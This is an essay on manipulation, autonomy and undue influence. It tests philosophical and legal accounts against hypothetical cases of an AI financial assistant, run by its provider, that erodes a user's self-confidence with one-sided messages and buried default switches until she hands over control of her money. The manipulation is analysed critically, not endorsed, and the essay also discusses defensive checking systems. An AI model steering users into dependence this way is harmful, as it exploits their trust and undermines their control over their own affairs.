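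In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, Renzo (2021) starts with how the manipulated person responds to reasons. A manipulator intentionally leads her either to fail to do what she has reason to do or to do it for the wrong reason. This works only if she deliberates, so hitting her on the head isn't manipulation, even though it also stops her from acting on her reasons. Tom Sawyer manipulates his friends by feigning enthusiasm for painting the fence so that they will decide for themselves to paint it.

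This describes the self-doubt case well. Mira reads the form carefully and reaches her own decision, from premises the provider selected. Renzo's second possibility also means the verdict doesn't depend on how the investments perform. Even if Mira has good reason to hand over her finances, she does so because she thinks she is incompetent, and that is the wrong reason.

People have several kinds of reason, and it isn't obvious which kind a manipulator must interfere with. Mira might have financial reasons to use the assistant, while her wish to run her own affairs is a reason not to.

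Gorin's conditions also cover too much. Cohen observes that a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons and that nobody would call it manipulation. The second condition might even count the comparison case as manipulation, if the provider gave Mira a complete and honest description of the assistant only because it wanted her fees.

Cohen thinks that ulterior motives matter only in some settings. In Cohen's example, David hopes that Dina will bring her friend to a party, and he truthfully tells Dina that she would meet useful people there. Cohen sees no manipulation if Dina had asked for his opinion, but does if David approached her knowing that she was attracted to him. Gorin's definition includes nothing about who raised the subject, so readers have to judge for themselves whether that matters. In Mira's case, the assistant made the offer without being asked,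 when she had come to depend on its opinion, and this seems to count against the provider.

### One definition, a cluster or a legal right

Trickery and pressure seem to have little in common, and some philosophers accept that they are two separate kinds of manipulation. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) tries to unite them by arguing that every manipulator influences people by inducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention. In pressure, it is akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgment. A parent who buys a child a phone to stop the nagging, while still thinking it a bad idea, makes this second kind of mistake.

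Probably not all manipulative pressure works this way. Carola might sensibly judge that a bad lunch is better than the risk of Mark hurting himself. If so, she acts on her better judgment and makes no mistake, but Mark has still manipulated her.

Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster concept instead of looking for conditions that all and only manipulation meets. Cases resemble clear examples to a greater or lesser degree, with no sharp boundary. His central metaphor is operating a person like a machine, which is more apt the more an influence works inside someone's mind, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities, is hard to see through, has effects she doesn't want, and departs from what one would expect in the situation. Most of these features apply to the self-doubt case, but fewer apply to the default case, since people half expect forms to come with boxes already ticked.

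A concept without a sharp boundary can still be useful. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, borrow the example of mountains, which geologists study without an exact definition of "mountain". They add that if cases of manipulation share no single feature, there may be no single moral objection to all of them. But a matter of degree is as awkward for a bank here as it was with "substantial" understanding.

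Sunstein doubts that manipulation can be defined precisely, but he proposes a legal right against certain forms of it, which would only require roughly identifying the kinds that governments ought to regulate. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) offers a working description of manipulation as influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Sunstein applies the right to AI and to "sludge", meaning deliberate efforts to make an action harder than it needs to be so that people won't take it. The buried off switch in the default case is a good example, and a regulator could establish that from the menus without knowing what Mira was thinking. One-sided messages would be harder to regulate, because almost all advertising is one-sided.

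The debate is still open. *Manipulation*, by De Marco and Davies, introduces an exchange between Noggle and Cohen in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, and four more philosophers are due to comment in March 2027.

In these accounts, only Gorin's second condition gives any reason to find manipulation in the comparison case. The accounts differ on the other two cases.

| Account | Default case | Self-doubt case |
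|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Depends on how easily Mira could have seen the switch | Yes, since she cannot easily see what the messages omit |
| Trickery | Doubtful if the provider wanted only a signature | Yes, though on Barnhill's version perhaps not if it serves her interests |
| Pressure | No | Slight |
| Failure to track reasons | Yes | Yes, even if she had good reason to sign |
| Induced mistake | Yes, since she approves something by oversight | Yes, since she misjudges herself |
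| Cluster concept | Some resemblance to clear cases | Strong resemblance |
| Legal right | Probably, because of the buried switch | Uncertain |

The self-doubt case is manipulation on most of these accounts, even though it was hard to fault based on what Mira understood. The accounts are more divided on the default case, although her consent there was plainly defective on the earlier view.

### Whether manipulation takes away the choice

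Even if the provider manipulated Mira, the decision might still have been her own. Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with autonomy. Her first argument is that manipulators do not take away their victims' choices and usually count on their victims to choose.

Renzo gives an example that supports her. Al dislikes Clint, so he shows Bianca convincing but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. In a second version, odd lighting creates the same impression by accident. In a third, Al makes an honest mistake and passes it on. Bianca deliberates equally well in all three. If the decision is hers when the lighting misleads her, it is hard to see why it isn't hers when Al does. Similarly, if Mira had lost confidence in herself through a run of bad luck and signed the same form, few people would deny that she had made that decision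 herself.

One reply is to broaden the idea of autonomy, so that people lose some of it when false beliefs make it harder to achieve the ends they have chosen. This seems right, but bad lighting would reduce Bianca's autonomy just as much, so the reply does not explain what is special about manipulation. Taylor's view that only another person's control undermines autonomy does distinguish the cases. But Buss would presumably ask in what sense Al controls Bianca if she makes up her own mind.

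Renzo concedes that Bianca is no less responsible when Al deceives her than when the lighting misleads her. But he argues that Al's deception changes who should bear the harm, because Al's liability comes before hers and can replace it altogether. He is writing about who may be harmed in self-defence, but the idea might extend to money. Mira's permission could then be her own decision, even if the provider had to cover the losses because it manipulated her into giving it. Whether she authorised the trades would be a separate question from whether she should pay for them, though people tend to treat the two as one.

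Buss's second argument is that a rational, autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable, and courtship may require a good deal of it. One can accept this and still hold that the manipulation such a person would welcome is not the wrongful kind. For example, someone who enjoys a little strategic charm from a suitor has not agreed to the same treatment from a company that wants to manage her savings.

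### Manipulation that benefits its target

Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does. If it were, Mira would have no complaint against an assistant that manipulated her but made her richer. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two other grounds for objecting. The Kantian ground is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfare ground is that manipulators replace the choices of people who probably know their own situation best with the choices of outsiders who know less. The welfare ground is weaker against an assistant that has access to all of Mira's transactions, because it may have more information than she does about where her money goes, though not necessarily about what she wants it for.

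Some helpful manipulation supports a decision the person has already made. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Gorin describes a doctor who words the options so that a severely depressed patient will choose in line with her own considered judgment, which her depression makes hard to follow. It is hard to see either woman as the victim of an attack on her autonomy. Still, it would have been better if Irving had helped in another way, which suggests that the manipulation counts against what he did, though not decisively.

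In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation as such is not wrong even to that extent, because no objectionable feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. One of his examples of innocent manipulation is calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier. The provider in the self-doubt case did the opposite, so his view does little to defend its conduct.

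Mira's situation also differs from Tonya's because Mira hadn't decided to hand over her finances before the messages began. If she had resolved to stop buying shares on impulse, and the assistant had exaggerated the danger one evening to hold her to it, the two cases would be similar. But the provider chose the goal as well as the method. Renzo objects to well-meant manipulation because the manipulator imposes an end on someone instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. That objection applies here however much money Mira makes.

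A choice that looks foolish also doesn't show that someone was manipulated. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described a range of sales practices as manipulative, and Sarah Skwire objected that they had done so partly because they thought consumers' choices were irrational. She thought this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than Akerlof and Shiller. An auditor who believes that no sensible person would let software trade with $2,000 a month might likewise conclude that someone had misled every customer who signed, including Mira in the comparison case.

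## Free delegation as what a person would endorse on reflection

If an auditor thinks Mira's permission was foolish, that shows only that the two of them disagree. It might be better to ask Mira whether she stands by it, once she has had a chance to think. Reflective endorsement means standing by a decision after considering it and how one came to make it. In several theories, a decision is autonomous if it passes this test, but the theories differ on what the person has to consider and under what conditions.

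### Desires about desires

A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish she didn't want it. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory on this kind of conflict. *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics* (White, 2017) summarises it. Someone has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one she acts on. On this theory, her action is autonomous if the desire behind it matches that volition. Frankfurt was writing about free will (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*), but philosophers of autonomy adopted his account.

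On this theory, a person can govern herself even when she acts on a desire she couldn't have resisted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares an addict who would rather resist her irresistible urge with one who has no objection to her addiction. On this kind of account, only the second addict governs herself.

Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view. According to *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook, Dworkin defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. He called the definition "content-free" because it places no limits on what an autonomous person may want. Mira could leave every financial decision to a machine and still be autonomous, provided she identified with her wish to do so. Dworkin later dropped this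 condition and required only that she be able to ask whether she identifies with the wish.

Some philosophers think that the content of a choice does matter. On their view, someone who lives under another's command is not autonomous, however freely she chose that life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this view reserves autonomy for ways of life the theorist approves of. It would also rule out some grants of broad standing authority to an AI, even by a person who had thought hard about it and preferred to spend her time on something else.

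The comparison case easily qualifies as free delegation on Frankfurt's account. In the default case, Mira has no wish for the assistant to trade, so she has nothing to endorse or reject until she finds the switch. In the self-doubt case, she wants the assistant to take over and is relieved that it will. Her decision qualifies as free, because Frankfurt's account sets no conditions on where her higher-order attitudes came from or whether they fit the facts.

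Critics ask why second-order desires should have special authority, since they are also desires. If they need the support of third-order desires, those need support too, and so on without end. *Respect for Autonomy* adds that a strong desire can produce its own approval, as when an alcoholic's craving leads him to accept his drinking. Frankfurt later replaced the higher-order desire with an attitude he called "satisfaction", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. Other theorists appeal to the lasting values, beliefs and desires that make up the person. White thinks this stops the regress, since it makes no sense to ask whether the attitudes that constitute someone are really hers.

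That reply works better for a passing whim than for a belief shaped by daily conversations with an assistant. If Mira comes to think she is hopeless with money, the belief may last for years, and it would then be one of the attitudes that make her who she is.

### How the person came to want it

Alfred Mele's best-known case concerns two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely long hours because she values philosophy above almost everything else, and she came to her values by herself. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully endorses her priorities when she reflects on them.

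Ann and Beth have the same attitudes, so they are equally autonomous on any theory based only on present attitudes. Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous with respect to these values, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's control over her own mind.

John Christman therefore adds a historical condition. When a person considers how a desire came about, she must not feel alienated from it, meaning that she must not disown it or feel that it isn't hers, and distorting influences must not have produced her reflection. Requiring only that she not be alienated avoids the ambiguity of requiring her to "identify" with the desire. Identifying could mean admitting that one has the desire, which even an unwilling addict does, or approving of it, in which case people's faults would never be their own.

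Christman's condition plausibly explains what is wrong in the self-doubt case. If Mira found out that the provider had picked out her mistakes and left out her successes, she might be angry and want to withdraw her permission. In the default case, she might not mind learning that the switch was already on, because she would have turned it on anyway. She would then accept the arrangement, but this doesn't mean she authorised the trades the assistant made before she knew about it.

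The messages are far from brainwashing, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates ordinary manipulation from the "global" kind, which reprograms most of a person's mental states, and notes that few philosophers have explored how the two are related. Mira's case falls between them. She can still reason and could stop reading the messages, but they have gone on for months and changed how she sees herself.

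Relational theories of autonomy may describe Mira better. They hold that a person's reasoning counts as self-government only if she has some self-respect and trust in her own judgment, and that other people can keep her from having either. Mira can still follow an argument, but she has lost this trust. A run of bad luck could have had the same effect, so these theories explain what she has lost without showing that the provider did anything wrong.

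### What a person would choose under better conditions

Instead of asking what Mira thinks of her decision now, one can ask what she would think of it if she knew more and had time to consider it. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, uses this idea to define deception and manipulation by AI systems. A person is in "semi-ideal conditions" with respect to a question or a choice if:

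1. someone has presented her with all the available information that is relevant to it, and
2. she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

Available information means information that humanity as a whole can access, for instance on the public internet. Tarsney does not assume that Mira draws the right conclusions from it, or even that she deliberates well. He keeps the conditions modest because he wants researchers to be able to put real people in something close to them and see what they decide, which would be impossible if the conditions required perfect rationality.

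A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the recipient's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. A "statement" can be any length, so months of messages could count as one. A person endorses a belief or choice if she judges it appropriate for her actual circumstances, so someone who knows very little may be right to seek advice before deciding, even though she would not need it if she were fully informed.

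For example, suppose Mira would have kept managing her own money if the assistant had said nothing. Its messages are manipulative if they tend to make her sign and if, given the information and time to reflect, she would consider signing worse for her than continuing to manage her own money.

These definitions don't mention what the AI system believes or intends, which would be hard to establish. They also avoid any official view of what is good for people. Tarsney wants to rule out paternalism. He worries that a system designed to give people justified beliefs might hide evidence of vaccine side effects so that they correctly conclude that vaccines are generally safe. He also doesn't require manipulation to be hidden, because people can know that an advertisement is manipulating them and still buy the product.

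The definition of manipulation depends entirely on what the influence leads a person to do. If a well-informed Mira would have signed anyway, the messages did not manipulate her into signing, however one-sided they were. That seems too lenient, but Tarsney's definition of deception partly makes up for it, because the messages may still have moved her view of how well she manages money further from what she would believe with all the evidence.

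The definition of "available" is a more awkward problem. The decisions that turned out well for Mira appear in her bank records, which are not public, so strictly speaking she could be in semi-ideal conditions without seeing those records. For personal advice, available information should presumably also include the user's and the system's records.

To test a system for manipulation, evaluators would compare what people choose before they see its output, what they choose afterwards, and what they endorse under conditions close to semi-ideal. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work per model, so he proposes that other AI systems do much of the checking. These "defensive systems" would assess AI-generated statements and attach the context a reader needs, such as a relevant fact the statement omits.

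He would support them with three rules of "extreme transparency". "Which bot?" rules would require AI-generated content to identify the exact version of the model that produced it. "What prompt?" rules would require a record of the instructions given to the model. "Original output" rules would require the model's full, unedited text, to prevent selective quotation. He suggests that a code on the content could give people access to all of this. He thinks records kept by AI companies would be easier to enforce than hidden marks in the text, especially in short messages.

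The rule about prompts would help Mira most. If the provider had told the assistant in its prompt to bring up her losses and never her gains, she or her bank could read the instruction. But if the assistant had picked up the habit in training, the prompt might look harmless. In either case, a defensive system with access to her accounts could catch the pattern by comparing the assistant's messages with her whole record.

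### Authenticity as a condition of consent

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, considered whether consent should also have to be authentic, meaning that the person accepts her own motives on reflection, but decided against it. White gives two reasons. They wanted a test for individual actions, whereas authenticity seems to be about a person's character and whether her values are consistent over her life. They also thought the condition too demanding. People make deliberate choices that are out of character, and others ought to respect those choices. Many everyday decisions, such as which washing powder to buy, have nothing to do with anyone's deeper values.

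*Respect for Autonomy* supports the second point with less flattering examples. A man may cheat on his wife while truly wishing he weren't that sort of person, and most people would still say that he acted autonomously. The chapter also discusses Agnieszka Jaworska's example of a patient who has always said he would refuse invasive treatment at the end of his life, but asks for it when the time comes because a few more days matter to him more than he had expected. It would be cruel to deny his request because it did not fit his settled values.

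White accepts that authenticity is the wrong test for small decisions but wants to keep it for high-stakes ones that somebody has challenged. Doctors usually question a patient's competence when they think her choice is bad for her, and they may take the choice itself as proof that she hasn't understood. If the choice fits values she has long held, they have a reason to let it stand. Likewise, in the comparison case, if Mira has long wanted to spend less time on her finances, an auditor who found her permission foolish would have weak grounds for overruling her.

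It would help her less in the self-doubt case. White cites the complaint that doctors may find a patient competent when she agrees with them and incompetent when she refuses. A provider has even less reason to question a customer who agrees, since it earns money from her agreement. Because Mira would be doing what the provider wanted, nobody would think to check whether the decision fitted her values.

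The objection that authenticity demands too much is mainly a problem for theories that require people to have actually reflected. Few people reflect on which washing powder to buy, but most would stand by their choice if asked. Tarsney requires only this hypothetical endorsement, and so does Anthropic's guidance for its own models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, says that reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". A user may want Claude to write some code for her without wanting to learn to write it herself. The situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

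This is a sensible standard for coding help. But the model has to estimate what a user would endorse, and it may have influenced the preferences it bases that estimate on. If Mira has told her assistant every week that she is bad with money, the assistant has plenty of evidence that she would endorse relying on it.

### When the system has shaped the person who reflects

In the self-doubt case, Mira looks back on the decision after months of messages. If the messages have convinced her that she can't manage money, she will probably approve of the permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general objection that when someone has manipulated or oppressed a person, her judgments about herself may be just as tainted as the decisions she is judging. Reflecting again wouldn't help, because she would bring the same beliefs to it.

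Tarsney's conditions do not solve the problem. They give Mira information and time, but he deliberately leaves her character and reasoning as they are. Even if she saw her complete record, she might put every good decision down to luck.

One possible reply is to consult Mira's earlier views. Before the messages began, she might have refused to hand over her investments, and the assistant would have had no influence on that refusal. But people also change their minds for good reasons. Jaworska's patient would lose his treatment if his earlier views settled the matter. Mira may also not have known then how much she was paying in late fees, and an honest adviser who told her might have changed her mind.

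It seems better to ask whether the earlier Mira would have agreed to the method. She would probably have let an assistant go through her accounts and tell her frankly what it found, even if this might lead her to give up managing them. She would hardly have agreed to months of messages that mentioned only her mistakes. This test allows her to change, and it allows for people who want harsh treatment, such as someone who asks a coach to be merciless. But it only works if there was a time before the influence began. A person who has used an assistant since childhood may have no earlier views to consult.

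Christman's condition suggests telling her the full history instead. Suppose someone shows Mira the messages next to the successes they left out, and explains that the provider chose the messages to get her to sign. If she then rejects the permission, that is fairly strong evidence against it, because she does so despite everything that pushed her towards accepting it. If she still stands by it, that is much weaker evidence in its favour. She might say the messages were hard on her but she needed to hear them. Beth could likewise learn about the brainwashers and be grateful to them, because she now has Ann's values and thinks her old life was a waste.

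Even when a person rejects her delegation on reflection, the rejection should be interpreted with care, because the way someone presents the facts can sway her. In the comparison case, a hostile reporter could tell Mira that the provider had tested 20 versions of its sign-up page and kept the one that brought in the most customers. She might well feel manipulated. But she chose the limit and weighed the alternatives herself, and learning about the testing wouldn't change that.

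Mira could also reflect without the assistant. She might manage her own money for two months with the messages turned off, and then decide whether to renew the permission. This has a clear advantage over thinking harder, because it would give her new evidence about what she doubts. If she paid her bills on time and made no expensive mistakes, she would have grounds for trusting herself again. At the least, she should not ask the assistant whether to keep using it, though she may be inclined to turn there first.

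Two months alone would stop the influence but not undo it. A nervous person may do badly because she is nervous, and take this as proof that the messages were right. A human adviser might not be neutral either, especially one who wanted her business. Tarsney's defensive systems raise a similar worry, since somebody has to train them. He accepts that requiring people by law to use them would be desirable only with very strong assurances that the training was politically and ideologically neutral.

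Nobody reflects free of outside influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about self-government in general, and considers a theory incomplete if it stipulates that certain influences interfere with reasoning without explaining why those and not others. An endorsement theory therefore needs a way to tell influences that interfere with reflection from those that inform it. It could borrow a test from the philosophy of manipulation, such as whether the influence tracks reasons or whether it depends on Mira not knowing the whole story. But then endorsement would no longer be an independent test, because we would have to decide whether the messages were manipulative before trusting what Mira said about them.

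### People who defend choices they did not make

People may reflect sincerely but with altered values, and they may also be wrong about what they chose. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph in 12 of the trials, but in the other three used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. For some pairs, the experimenter also asked participants to explain their choice.

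The participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. The detection rate rises to no more than 26% if it includes participants who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. Those with unlimited time noticed more often, but even with the less similar pairs of faces, they spotted no more than 27% of the switches at once. Overall, the similarity of the faces made no difference.

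Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the substituted face had, so they could not have been reporting their original reasons. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, which suggests that some trace of the original decision remained. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the switch "choice blindness". Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were afraid to say so.

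Some of the same researchers later repeated the experiment with jams and teas. Shoppers tasted or smelled two varieties, chose one, and then tried it again from a container whose contents the researchers had secretly swapped. Even when the two varieties were very different, the shoppers detected no more than half of the swaps. Choice blindness has since become a tool for studying introspection. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Lund University, uses it to study how introspection fails without people being aware of it.

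These experiments give good reason not to treat a fluent explanation as proof that someone made a decision. They most resemble the default case, in which Mira ends up with a permission she never chose. If an interviewer asked why she lets the assistant trade, she might say that she is busy and the assistant seems to do well, and she might believe it. A provider could record the conversation and present it as evidence of her endorsement.

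The experiments are weaker evidence about considered reflection. The participants had little to lose by ending up with the wrong face or jam, and many may have liked both options. They explained their choices on the spot, without records to check or time to reconsider. Johansson and colleagues accept that people can form detailed intentions, and warn only against assuming that people do so in everyday decisions. In the comparison case, Mira would probably notice if someone changed the limit she had chosen.

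After participants caught a switch, they became suspicious and watched more closely, so the researchers excluded all of their later trials, which significantly lowered the overall detection rate. These participants may have been more observant to begin with. But if suspicion helped them catch later switches, it matters what Mira knows before anyone asks for her opinion. Her answer would count for more if she had first learned that the toggle was already on when she opened the form.

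## Undue influence and the burden of proof

In the self-doubt case, the messages have shaped Mira's own account of why she signed, so asking her may not settle whether the decision was hers. Courts have long faced a similar difficulty with people who gave property to someone they trusted. Under the doctrine of undue influence, courts set aside transactions obtained by abusing trust or power over another person. A judge can often apply the doctrine without working out what the person was thinking, by looking at the relationship between the parties and at what the weaker one agreed to. If both look suspicious, the stronger party has to explain the transaction.

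### Actual and presumed influence

The leading English case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals together. In seven of them, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company. When the bank tried to take the home, she argued that her husband had used undue influence to get her to sign. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) still counts the case among the most prominent on the subject. The UK Supreme Court returned to the subject in June 2025.

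Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the judges supported, described two forms of undue influence. The first, which lawyers call actual undue influence, is open pressure, such as unlawful threats. In the second, someone takes unfair advantage of influence he has gained over another person. He may not have to do anything in particular to persuade her, because if she trusts him to look after her affairs, she may be inclined to agree to whatever he proposes.

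A person who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it. In the second kind of case, though, she usually needs to prove only that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for explanation, meaning that the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it. The court may then infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it. Lawyers call this presumed undue influence.

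Lord Nicholls illustrated how the burden of proof can shift with a case from 1881, in which an impoverished father had his children pledge their future inheritance towards his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure. But the children were still partly under their father's control and seemed to know little about business, so the father had to justify what they had signed. He did not appear in court, and the children won.

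Lord Clyde, another of the judges in *Etridge*, objected to dividing cases into actual and presumed influence because he thought it confused what undue influence is with how people prove it. The question is still whether the person agreed of her own free will, and the presumption decides who loses if the evidence doesn't settle it.

Dependence is therefore a ground for suspicion, but it is not enough for a court to presume undue influence. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume it behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent, or every client's agreement to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. Even the wives' guarantees did not ordinarily call for explanation, because a couple's fortunes usually rise and fall together. The worse the deal is for the weaker party, the better the explanation has to be. This seems a sensible reply to Prunkl's point that everyone depends on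 others, because a court can accept that dependence is normal and still ask for an explanation when a dependent person agrees to something unusual.

### Which relationships raise suspicion

Courts skip the first step for some relationships. A child, a ward, a solicitor's client, a doctor's patient or the beneficiary of a trust does not have to prove that she trusted the other party, who cannot deny having influence over her but can still deny abusing it. CAUL OER Collective's *Undue influence*, a chapter of an Australian textbook, adds religious advisers and their disciples to the list. The list does not include spouses or, normally, a bank and its customer.

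Anyone else has to prove trust on the facts. In *Johnson v Buttress*, an Australian case described in the textbook, a widower with little business experience came to rely on a friend of his late wife for financial and emotional support, and then transferred land to her. The court presumed undue influence, and the friend could not rebut the presumption. Courts consider factors such as emotional dependence, education, business sense and whether the person had independent advice. Mira's habit of checking small purchases with the assistant, and apologising for them, would be good evidence of similar reliance.

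One could instead add AI assistants to the list. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and so cultivate the delegation and trust that fiduciary law requires. (A fiduciary is someone who must act in another's interests, such as a trustee.) This is a good argument for a product that manages someone's money. But people also use assistants to fix spreadsheets and find recipes, and a rule covering every user would treat many of them as dependent when they aren't.

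*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) objects to lists for a related reason. It discusses chatbots that address users in a caring voice, and rules that give special protection to groups such as minors and older adults. It argues that lists of such groups are never complete, that a person can become vulnerable within months, after a divorce or a lost job, and that a label can stigmatise people and give others an excuse to overrule them. The paper proposes looking instead for vulnerable situations, defined by the user's condition, what the user and the system talk about, how their relationship is developing, and the setting, including whether the system has a lasting memory and whether its maker profits from engagement. Belonging to one of the groups would still raise the initial level of protection.

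One of the five situations Xu and colleagues describe concerns autonomy, and arises when a person's ability to decide is impaired, under pressure or at risk of replacement. One sign of it is that she delegates consequential choices. The system may steer her through framing, order and warmth, or it may take over her decisions one at a time until she stops forming reasons of her own. Xu and colleagues note that she may be entirely satisfied with the result, and conclude that "surface consent is therefore not evidence of autonomy".

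Xu and colleagues describe the self-doubt case well, but they go too far in saying that a system should never treat agreement in such a situation as authorisation. Taken literally, that rule would stop anyone who had grown dependent from authorising anything, even after taking good advice. A rebuttable presumption would give Mira's agreement little weight at first and let other evidence restore it. Xu and colleagues also expect the AI system to recognise these situations during the conversation, which they concede is more than current systems reliably do. In Mira's case, the assistant that wore down her confidence would also have to detect that she had lost it.

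### What the adviser has to do

The stronger party can defeat the inference by showing that the other person acted freely, and will often point to independent advice she received. The House of Lords held that such advice is only one part of the evidence. A person can fully understand a transaction and still enter it under someone else's influence, so the court must consider whether the advice freed her from that influence. By this standard, Mira's careful reading of the form in the self-doubt case would do little to help the provider show that she acted freely.

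The Court of Appeal had wanted solicitors to satisfy themselves that a client was free from improper influence, and to stop acting for her if she wasn't and still wanted to sign. Lord Nicholls thought this went much too far. Many wives would be outraged by the questions, solicitors usually lack the material to answer them, and the inquiry would be expensive. He also thought that a wife may enter a financially unwise transaction for her own reasons. A solicitor should refuse to continue only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her. Otherwise, he has four main tasks:

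1. He explains the documents and their practical consequences, including that she could lose her home or go bankrupt.
2. He explains how serious the risks are. This covers the sums involved, the bank's power to change the loan without asking her, and what she and her husband could afford to repay.
3. He tells her clearly that she has a choice and that the decision is hers alone.
4. He checks that she wants to go ahead, and asks whether she would prefer him to negotiate, for instance for a lower limit on what she might owe.

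The solicitor must do this face to face with the wife, in plain language and without her husband present. He must also tell her that he is there because the bank will use his involvement to answer any later claim that her husband overbore her.

The bank writes to the wife directly, asks her to name a solicitor, sends him the financial details and waits for his written confirmation. It does not have to investigate the marriage, but if it suspects that her husband has misled her, it must tell the solicitor why. Lord Nicholls wanted banks to take steps of this kind whenever someone guarantees another's debts and the relationship between the two isn't commercial. That threshold is deliberately far lower than the one for inferring undue influence, because the steps cost little and taking them doesn't accuse anyone.

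Counsel for the wives argued that the advice was often perfunctory and the whole system a charade. Lord Nicholls agreed that the poor quality of the advice was the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals, so he spelled out the solicitor's tasks. Even a solicitor who performs them well may not discover what has happened between the couple. His advice makes a wife less likely to misunderstand what she is signing, but if she is afraid of her husband, or convinced that he knows best, she may listen politely and sign anyway, as Mira might.

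### Presumptions in practice

A presumption helps only if someone goes to court, and undue influence cases often cost more than the complainant can hope to recover. In response to elder abuse, several jurisdictions have made these cases more worthwhile by creating new presumptions of undue influence, allowing people to sue over it as a form of elder abuse, and increasing the remedies against those who acted in bad faith.

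Data on nearly 7,000 recent probate and trust cases in California, which has led this movement, suggest that the changes worked. Heirs and beneficiaries who invoked the newer rules obtained a larger share of their maximum possible recovery than those who relied only on the traditional doctrine. Outcomes had no meaningful link to the parties' relationship to the dead person, although critics had long suspected judges and juries of using a vague doctrine to protect that person's family. A drawback of the newer rules is that people can, and often do, file both a probate petition and a civil claim over the same events.

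These results show that changing the rules can change what complainants recover, but they are weaker evidence that the presumptions identify real cases of undue influence. California changed the remedies as well as the burden of proof, and the recoveries include settlements, which a defendant may agree to simply because losing has become more expensive. Inheritance disputes also differ from Mira's situation because the person whose choice is in question has died, and others who want the money have a strong reason to sue. Mira is alive, but she is unlikely to complain about the assistant as long as she believes she can't manage without it.

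Mira could also lose her claim by waiting too long. In *Allcard v Skinner*, the nineteenth-century case from which much of this law comes, a woman tried to recover property she had given to a religious order while she was a member. The court accepted that the order had unduly influenced her but rejected her claim because she had waited six years after the influence ended. Because the court counted the delay from the end of the influence, not from the gift, time may not yet have started to count against Mira if the assistant is still sending her the same messages.

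### Whether the doctrine fits an AI system

Paterson and Bant (2026) note in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that courts generally apply the doctrine to influence between humans. Because an AI system isn't sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined, a provider might argue that the assistant cannot abuse anyone's trust.

The AI's lack of a mind is a poor defence if people at the provider planned the messages. Those people set the purpose, and the company profits when more customers hand over control. Courts accept that a bank, which also has no mind of its own, can acquire a dominating influence over a customer and be held responsible for it.

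The defence is stronger if nobody planned the messages and the assistant picked up the habit in training. Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence means someone has misused influence, and an accident is not obviously misuse. Haughey rejects that reading in *The Fiduciary Explanation for Presumed Undue Influence*, arguing that actual undue influence concerns coercive or deceptive behaviour, whereas presumed undue influence is a branch of fiduciary law. When Mira defers to an adviser, she gives the adviser access to her judgment solely to serve her interests. An adviser who gains an unauthorised benefit from that access is liable, whatever the motive and whether or not she loses anything. Marks reports a similar idea from Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and would judge them by objective standards rather than by intent.

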